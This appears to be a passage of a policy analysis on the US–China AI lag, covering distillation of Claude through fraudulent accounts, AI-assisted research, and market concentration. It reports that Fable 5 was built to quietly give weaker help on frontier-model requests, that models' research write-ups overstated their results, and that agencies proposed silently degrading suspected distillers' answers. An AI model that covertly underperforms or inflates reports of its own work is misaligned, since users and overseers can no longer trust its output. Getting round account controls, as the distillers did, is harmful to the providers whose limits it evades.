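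These objections concern catching up completely. If a follower needs a few weeks or months to work out a new method and three more months to train with it, it will trail by roughly four to seven months, which is close to the measured lag between China and the United States. Rebuilding methods could therefore explain much of the lag when new ideas drive progress, but less of it when progress comes mainly from larger training runs.

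### The dispute over distillation

Distillation does best on Epoch AI's test because followers gain much more from it than leaders do. It is also the most contested channel. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three developers went through resellers that spread requests across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those from unrelated customers.

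According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against a marking scheme. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly sought Claude's skills in programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. A laboratory can therefore start to copy a rival model's new skills within a day of their release.

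In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign (Euronext, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave higher figures for several companies. The table shows Anthropic's counts for 2026 and the daily averages calculated from them.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
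|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap, so adding them would double-count some exchanges. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times everything Anthropic had attributed to it in February. If each exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, Alibaba collected roughly 1.5 trillion tokens in three months. That is a tenth of the text Meta used to train Llama 3, and hundreds of times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

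The US government backed the companies' claims. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another Chinese developer, StepFun. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these firms' strategy. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, but they offered no direct evidence of state involvement, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

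China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A commentary in Huxiu argues that Anthropic used the word "attack" for three different complaints: breach of contract, fake accounts, and the forwarding of users' requests to Claude without their knowledge. On this view, Anthropic aimed to persuade Congress to outlaw training on another model's outputs. The commentary also calls the Chinese founders politically foolish for taking the risk.

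American companies are divided as well. In July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse distillation with unauthorised access to data, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some signatories have a stake in the issue, since Nvidia sells chips to model developers everywhere and Meta releases open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusation alongside the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright case over its own training data.

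The law on distillation is unclear. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regard it as a breach of their terms of service, which makes it a matter of contract. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that the companies lobbied instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

The American companies that accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling their models also compete with them, and only the companies can see the records behind their figures. Anthropic also favours tighter chip controls. It argues that much of China's progress comes from American models, so that progress does not show that the controls are ineffective. Anthropic's lead also matters to investors as it prepares to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) asks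 how well it can defend its position against Chinese rivals. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank that favours strong action, describes the companies' totals as unverified allegations.

The best independent evidence comes from China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs in training. The practice is therefore well established, but it is much less certain how much data each company took and how much that data helped.

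### How much of the lag distillation explains

In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). At the growth rate that Fogelson and colleagues use, the extra six to nine months correspond to 3.4 to 6 times as much effective compute. That is compatible with Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but a sixfold saving is as large as the most generous evidence allows. Chhabra also seems to assume that Chinese developers would have found no substitute, such as distilling from each other's open models.

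Release dates help to test individual accusations. The agencies say a distillation campaign that began in late 2024 contributed to DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and they list the American models it targeted. Most of those models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. Only the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough to have contributed to the original R1.

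In a more recent case, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, by scaling01's count. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Five weeks is too short for a large pretraining run, so Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the later stages of training. K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 163 for Fable 5. SCSP warns that such close scores do not prove distillation was the cause, because benchmarks cannot separate its effect from advances in Chinese engineering.

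White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that distilled models look comparable on selected tests but lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) and ASIS International. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this description, although training for the well-known tests could also explain them.

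*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro performs poorly for the compute that went into it, which might be expected of a model trained without the outputs of American models. But Epoch makes the same guess about two of xAI's Grok models, so the ban may explain little of the poor performance.

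### Countermeasures

American companies have responded by using software to spot suspicious patterns of requests, checking new accounts more strictly, and sharing intelligence about offenders. By July Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week, according to Chhabra. The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. This could harm honest customers, because a company that uses a model heavily for its own business can look much like a distiller.

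A House committee found in April that Chinese users had kept their access through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls, according to ASIS International. Anthropic reported in October that, in early measurements, new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99% and blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic can count only the distillation it recognises, so the real reduction may be smaller.

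Chinese developers' behaviour supports the claim that the safeguards work. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that many Chinese firms turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access. The switch also shows the limits of companies acting alone, since a developer needs only one strong model to distil from. If Chhabra is right about how much distillation helps, and every leading American company managed to stop it, Chinese developers should fall a further six to nine months behind. Any such effect would appear mainly in models they train in 2027.

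### Bought tasks and theft

Developers in both countries buy reinforcement learning tasks from the same American vendors, but this channel does poorly on Epoch AI's test because the developer with more chips can use more tasks.

Stealing a leading model's weights would help a follower most, because the thief would immediately have all the model's abilities without paying for research or training. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that China's methods include ordinary economic espionage as well as distillation, and that at their extreme they would involve substantial help from the state's security services. But the agencies' accusations in September concern the outputs of American models, not stolen weights. A single theft could erase a seven-month lag on the day it happened, but the lag would start to return unless the thief could then improve the model as fast as its original developer.

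### Whether diffusion is slowing

American developers and the US government began restricting several of these channels in 2026. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview more than three months before the public could use a comparable model. In June, the Trump administration imposed broad restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, which members of Congress called a significant new use of export control powers (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). The restriction on Fable 5 came three days after its release, based on the dates in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

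Anthropic also limited how much its models would help people build rival ones. It designed Fable 5 to recognise requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the programmer Willison (2026) objected to a model that would silently corrupt its answers to slow down other people's research. A day later, he reported that Anthropic had apologised after widespread criticism and made the limit visible, with an older model now answering those requests.

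In October 2026 China's government proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The rules would therefore have little effect on the current flow of open models unless officials delayed or refused licences for new releases. In that case, American companies that build on Chinese models would lose more than the leading developers, which rely mainly on their own.

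There was no sign in the measured lag that diffusion had slowed by the summer of 2026, when Chinese models were closer to the frontier than in 2025. But most of the American restrictions date from June or later, so few models reflect them yet. They are likely to affect some channels more than others. Withholding a model prevents distillation while the model stays private, but rivals who hear what it can do still learn that the result is possible. That knowledge was enough for academics to approach AlphaFold 2's performance within months, without access to the system or its code.

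## Whether AI-assisted research widens a lead

Chinese developers can copy an American method within months, but during those months the Americans have a better model to work with. If that model speeds up their research, they may find the next method before the last one has spread. This loop, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that through this loop "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). In Sytsma's simulations, nearly all the runs that ended in a hundredfold income gap had a positive λx, the parameter that represents this loop.

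AI-assisted research does not by itself lengthen the time by which a follower trails the leader. Suppose two countries have equivalent chips and researchers, and one is seven months behind. When the follower's models reach the level of the leader's models today, they will help its researchers just as much. The follower will go through the same acceleration seven months later and stay seven months behind. The gap in capability will still widen, because the leader will make more progress in seven months than it does now. The lag grows only if the follower goes through the acceleration more slowly, perhaps because it has fewer chips for research or because the leader keeps its best models private.

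### When progress speeds itself up

Whitfill and Wu use a standard equation for research:

yearly gain in A = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a developer's algorithms, K is the compute it uses for experiments, and L is research labour. F combines compute and labour into research effort, and θ sets the scale. λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. φ determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

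Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI system can replace a human researcher and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows along with A. How much this helps depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments or testing ideas on small models. When σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps what any number of researchers can do.

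The table gives the condition for progress to keep accelerating in each case. The last column shows how the yearly growth rate of A changes each time A doubles, once AI researchers far outnumber people. It uses illustrative values of 0.6 for both φ and λ, and 0.45 for γ, compute's share in research.

| Substitution | Condition for accelerating progress | Growth rate after A doubles |
|---|---|---|
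| Easy (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 | 15% higher |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ) · λ > 1 | 5% lower |
| Hard (σ below 1) | φ > 1 | 24% lower |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the first. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers is already enough for runaway progress.

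People may also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, so the tasks only people can do limit overall progress. Better AI helps by reducing the share of such tasks and by doing more research with each chip. The model leaves out the compute for experiments and training, so it can show when AI labour could replace human labour but not whether a shortage of chips would then stop progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats human labour, experiments, training and the running of AI researchers as four separate possible bottlenecks, so removing one may leave progress limited by another.

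### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so σ would be high if the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which would allow AI-assisted research to speed itself up without more chips.

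The second version counts experiments near the size of the latest models, instead of raw compute. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

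The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in a large training run. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for model size should not have changed the first result, but the adjustment changed it completely. This favours the second version, but the data behind it are worse. They had no figures for research compute and assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that it spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

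Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Whitfill and Wu propose randomised trials, which a company could run by giving its research teams different amounts of compute, but no company has published such a trial.

### How far new methods depend on scale

In their study of the origin of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues provide evidence on whether small experiments are enough. They trained language models with up to 29 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each model needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed about eightfold, whereas multiplying the individual savings would have suggested a cut of nearly 22-fold.

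Some gains were much larger at scale. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy error target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed for 2023 training runs by a factor of 352. Hoffmann's discovery that developers should train on more text cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

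This supports Epoch AI's point that developers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, because an idea that helps only in large runs looks unimpressive in a small one.

However, the figure of 352 comes from extending a curve far beyond the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and it is sensitive to small errors in the slope. They also did not test changes in training data, which may matter more than any of the methods they did test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress. If so, the country with fewer chips is probably at less of a disadvantage than Gundlach and colleagues' results imply, because a developer can buy good data with money alone.

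### Why scarce chips slow the leader but hurt the follower more

In one commonly used formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With equal labour, a country with seven times as much research compute would make progress 2.4 times as fast. China's large pool of engineers could offset some of that advantage.

If AI systems did all the research labour, a country with seven times the chips could have seven times the labour as well as seven times the experiments, because AI researchers run on chips. Its advantage in research speed would then rise from 2.4 times to seven, and human talent would do much less to make up for a shortage of chips.

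But if σ is near zero, experiments limit progress in both countries. The country with seven times the compute can still run seven times as many experiments of a given size. Scarce compute can therefore prevent an explosion in AI progress while preserving a national lead.

A follower can reduce this disadvantage by training smaller models or by copying the leaders. If its models take a seventh of the compute to train, a follower with a seventh of the leader's research compute can run as many full-size trials as the leader. But Epoch AI notes that a follower could overtake the leaders only by finding better algorithms and data faster than they do, not by copying them. If AI does the research, finding those improvements will depend more on chips than it does now.

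### What AI contributed to research in 2026

AI systems have done poorly in tests of independent research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The test covered only two cases, but because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training.

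In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores do not show that they could have invented it.

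AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone, because human researchers spend much of their time on engineering. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

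The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

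Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to increase for the pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Training compute did not grow any faster, so all the extra progress had to come from better methods, which would have to arrive two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour has increased, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the increase at perhaps ten times by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

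Other evidence points in the same direction but is less dramatic. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher giving a personal view, calculates that eight times as much code would imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, provided code quality had not changed.

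In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's figure of 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and this compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. After including it, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, a Chinese developer with equally good AI tools but fewer chips would get much less of the speed-up.

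Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of its progress. In October it reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability kept rising at its usual rate, and the company attributed one unusually strong model to more compute and organisational investment. At most seven weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can be useful without speeding up overall progress. The October report is the better evidence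 because it rests on measurements, although an acceleration could have begun since.

### What each view predicts

Those who expect self-improvement to give the frontrunner a decisive lead argue that the gains compound. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress, better AI should raise it further. Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz notes that METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. The leader's researchers would also benefit first, because they can use a new model months before anyone outside the company.

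Others expect AI to speed up research more gradually and followers to get the same help later. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes observers who compare AI tools to modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which made people more productive without causing runaway progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study by Kirgis and colleagues, argues that benchmarks of AI research mislead because they cover narrow, easily checked tasks. As AI gets faster at those tasks, researchers would spend a larger share of their time choosing good questions and waiting for experiments. Chinese developers would use their own models, which are only months behind, and copy whatever American developers discovered.

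The past year offers a rough test. Suppose American progress doubled in speed in October 2025, while Chinese developers were seven months behind and kept to their old pace. They would have reached the October 2025 American level in May 2026. Their lag would then have grown by half a month every month, to about ten and a half months by December. If American progress had sped up by 1.4 times, METR's lower estimate, the lag would have grown to nine months. Most measurements put the lag at eight months or less, so Chinese developers have probably sped up too, through their own AI tools or by copying. But those measurements compare released models, and much of the acceleration METR found was in models that Anthropic had not released.

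The two views imply different dates for when a Chinese model will match Claude Fable 5.2. If Chinese developers now progress as fast as American ones, a seven-month lag implies a match around June 2027. If their research runs at only half the American speed, they will need 14 months to make seven months of American progress, which implies a match in about January 2028. A steady lag of four to eight months through 2027 would favour the gradual view, and a lag approaching a year would favour the other view.

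Backward-looking measures of the lag would be slow to show a new acceleration. If American research sped up again in December 2026, the gap in test scores would start to widen as soon as the resulting models came out. But the measured lag would not start to grow until Chinese models reached the level American models had in December. If Chinese models are still seven months behind, that would happen in the middle of 2027 at the earliest.

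## Whether two leading countries stay two

Even if China fell a year behind the United States, the two countries would still be ahead of everyone else. This arrangement is stable if no third country can reach the frontier, neither leader falls back to the level of the other countries, and the United States stays ahead of China. Each condition can fail separately. If China took the lead, there would still be two leading countries, but policies that relied on American leadership would fail.

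### What entry costs

Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars in hardware and energy, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. The cost of the most expensive run has therefore roughly doubled each year since 2023, a little slower than the 2.4-fold yearly growth Epoch AI found in an earlier study of runs since 2016.

Research costs much more than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A newcomer that wanted its own one-gigawatt data centre would need $38 billion before it could train anything.

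Staying a few months behind is far cheaper than leading. By Epoch AI's count, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $142 million in nine months. A year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyberattack tests. Many medium-sized governments could afford a few hundred million dollars a year. But the Chinese companies could also hire from a large pool of engineers at home and build on rivals' open models, and a government cannot buy those advantages quickly.

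### Why the price keeps rising

The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that industries develop differently as their markets grow, depending on what sets the cost of entry. In some, technology fixes that cost, such as the price of the cheapest workable cement plant. In others, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and each has to match its rivals.

In a simple textbook market with total sales S, each of N equal firms earns S/N² before fixed costs. Firms enter until those earnings just cover the fixed cost F, so the market supports √(S/F) firms. With sales of $160 billion and a fixed cost of $10 billion, it supports four firms. If sales quadruple and the fixed cost stays the same, there is room for eight. If the firms respond to the larger market by spending more on research, the fixed cost rises too. There is still room for only four firms if it quadruples, and for two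 if it rises sixteenfold.

Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested this theory on real industries and confirmed most of it. Market growth reduced minimum concentration more slowly where firms competed through research and advertising.

Frontier AI belongs in that group, but its record so far is mixed. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In the revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe fierce competition. They still argue that rising costs reduce the number of firms a market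 of a given size can support, but leave open whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

Revenue has recently grown faster than costs, at least at Anthropic. Its revenue rose 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. By Sutton's logic, the market may now have room for more firms than in 2024, although Anthropic won some of that revenue from rivals.

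Economists also disagree about whether the leading firms can keep their profits. In the model in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026), a developer with slightly better AI can set a price low enough to shut out its rivals. *Up the Stack* predicts that competition will push the price of running a model down towards its cost, leaving little to pay for training. In *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think the industry can stay innovative with only a few firms. They argue that developers now compete to build the best training environments, so an incumbent's large stock of data protects it less.

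These theories describe firms, and governments can change the result. A government can pay for a developer that the market would not support, or keep foreign rivals out. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, for example, so a better American model cannot easily take Chinese developers' customers at home. But a French or Korean developer has to compete with American models in its own country. Trade barriers therefore probably help keep China in the race while making it harder for a third country to join.

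### Reaching a past frontier

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a frontier model that costs $300 million to train today would cost about $38 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. If the cost of frontier runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, the best model at that point would cost about $1.7 billion.

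A company in a third country can now train a trillion-parameter model. France's Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At an assumed rental price of $3 to $5 per chip-hour, that run would have cost $17 million to $29 million, around a tenth or less of the cost of the most expensive run. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral then spent three weeks on further training, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, and released the weights in late October.

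Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Even if outside tests confirm this, the best open-weight models are behind the frontier. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the leading one, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on cyberattack tests. Mistral may therefore have caught up with Chinese developers in coding without getting close to American ones. Whether there are two leading countries depends partly on how close to the frontier a country must be to count as leading, because a well-run company in a third country can build models that trail it by six months or more.

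### Other countries and pooled compute

Large 4 also depends on American chips, like almost every other model from a third country. The US government can therefore influence who enters. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip exports to most countries, and the Trump administration later withdrew the rule. Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and offering other partners enough compute for less advanced work. Egan also suggests supplying those partners with useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier compute.

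**The Gulf states** have money and energy, and they approve projects quickly. Under a deal announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates would get a five-gigawatt AI campus and could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, two years of imports would exceed all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. But a country can host chips without building models, and American companies are among the main users of the new sites. In 2023 the Emirati model Falcon outscored Meta's LLaMA on some benchmarks, but its developers did not keep up as the leaders' spending grew.

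**South Korea and Japan** have bargaining power as suppliers to the industry, but neither has a developer near the frontier. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese companies make much of the equipment and materials that chip factories use. South Korea has no major publicly known cluster of AI chips in operation, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

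**Britain** has the researchers, but it lost one of the world's best laboratories to a richer buyer. DeepMind started in London, and Google bought it in 2014, so it counts towards the American lead.

**India** has many engineers but has been slow to build data centres. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai after buying the land, while OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

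Building data centres quickly matters more than most subsidies. Using a financial model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling electricity prices would cost it less. The table gives their estimates of the time from project approval to running chips.

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
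| United Arab Emirates, before the war in Iran | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies pool sites, power, capital and supply chains. Their coalition includes the United States, so it would strengthen one of the two leaders instead of creating a third. A bloc without the United States would start with very little compute. The European Union has under 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, which is at most half of what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. Ordinary businesses already use much of the EU's share.

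A third bloc would not need the most compute to compete, however. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its models held the top scores a year later. But Anthropic had experienced researchers and fast-growing revenue, whereas a group of governments would have to agree on who runs the project, where it is and who gets to use the results. More than a year after the European Commission announced its programme of AI "gigafactories", no construction had begun.

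### How one of the two could drop out

A country drops out if its lag grows until its models are no better than those of several other countries. The lag grows whenever the follower's effective compute grows more slowly than the leader's:

yearly increase in lag, in years = 1 − ln(follower's yearly growth factor) / ln(leader's yearly growth factor)

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows 11.5-fold a year, the figure given by Fogelson and colleagues. If the follower's compute grows eightfold a year, the follower falls about two months further behind each year, which other countries would hardly notice. If it grows only fourfold, the follower falls five months further behind each year, so a follower that starts seven months behind is nearly three years behind after five years.

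China would have roughly fourfold growth if its training compute kept growing at the usual rate but its methods stopped improving. That is very unlikely, because Chinese researchers develop many methods themselves. A shortage of chips would not be enough either, since even the seventeenfold gap that Rhodium Group projects under strict enforcement amounts to a lag of about 14 months. China would probably have to lose access to both chips and new methods, or AI-assisted research would have to speed up American progress much more than Chinese progress.

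A sudden shock is a greater threat to the United States' position than a gradual decline. According to Epoch AI, the data centre spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If investors lost confidence, American compute would grow more slowly, but the existing chips would keep working and the country would probably remain a leader. A war over Taiwan would be more serious because it could stop the supply of new chips to every American developer at once.

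Each country has several competing firms, so either could lose one and stay near the frontier. But having several firms gives little protection against a shock that hits all of them. All the leading American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan, and most Chinese developers depend on some mixture of Nvidia chips, stockpiled memory and the outputs of American models.

### How the lead could change hands

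A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but it cannot get ahead that way, because nothing is left to copy once the gap closes. To overtake, the follower must by then be doing its own research faster than the leader.

Even in Rhodium Group's most favourable case for China, the United States has three times as much compute as China in 2030. If better methods cut the compute needed 2.8-fold a year, Chinese developers would have to be about a year ahead in methods to make up the difference. They could also pool their chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. A new kind of AI that relied on something China has more of, such as data from factories and robots, could also change which country leads.

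A brief Chinese lead is much easier to imagine. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by only 64 days on one index when it was released, and the top score has passed between American companies several times within months. An excellent Chinese model released during a quiet period in the United States could hold the top score for a few weeks. That would embarrass Washington, but the American advantage in compute would remain.

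### What happened to earlier leads

Some technological leads lasted for generations, while others disappeared within a few years. The table gives five examples.

| Technology | Early lead | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | Britain, from the 1760s | American mills used British designs from 1790. By 1900 the United States made more manufactured goods than Britain |
| Nuclear weapons | United States, 1945 | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964 |
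| Semiconductor manufacturing | United States, from the late 1950s | Japan sold more chips by 1986, and the United States regained first place in 1993. Taiwan's TSMC has led in the most advanced manufacturing since about 2018 |
| Lithography machines | United States, 1978 | Japan's Nikon and Canon led by the late 1980s. The Dutch company ASML overtook them in the early 2000s and is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines |
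| Large jet engines | United States and Britain, about 1970 | General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce, with their partners, still make nearly all engines for large Western airliners |

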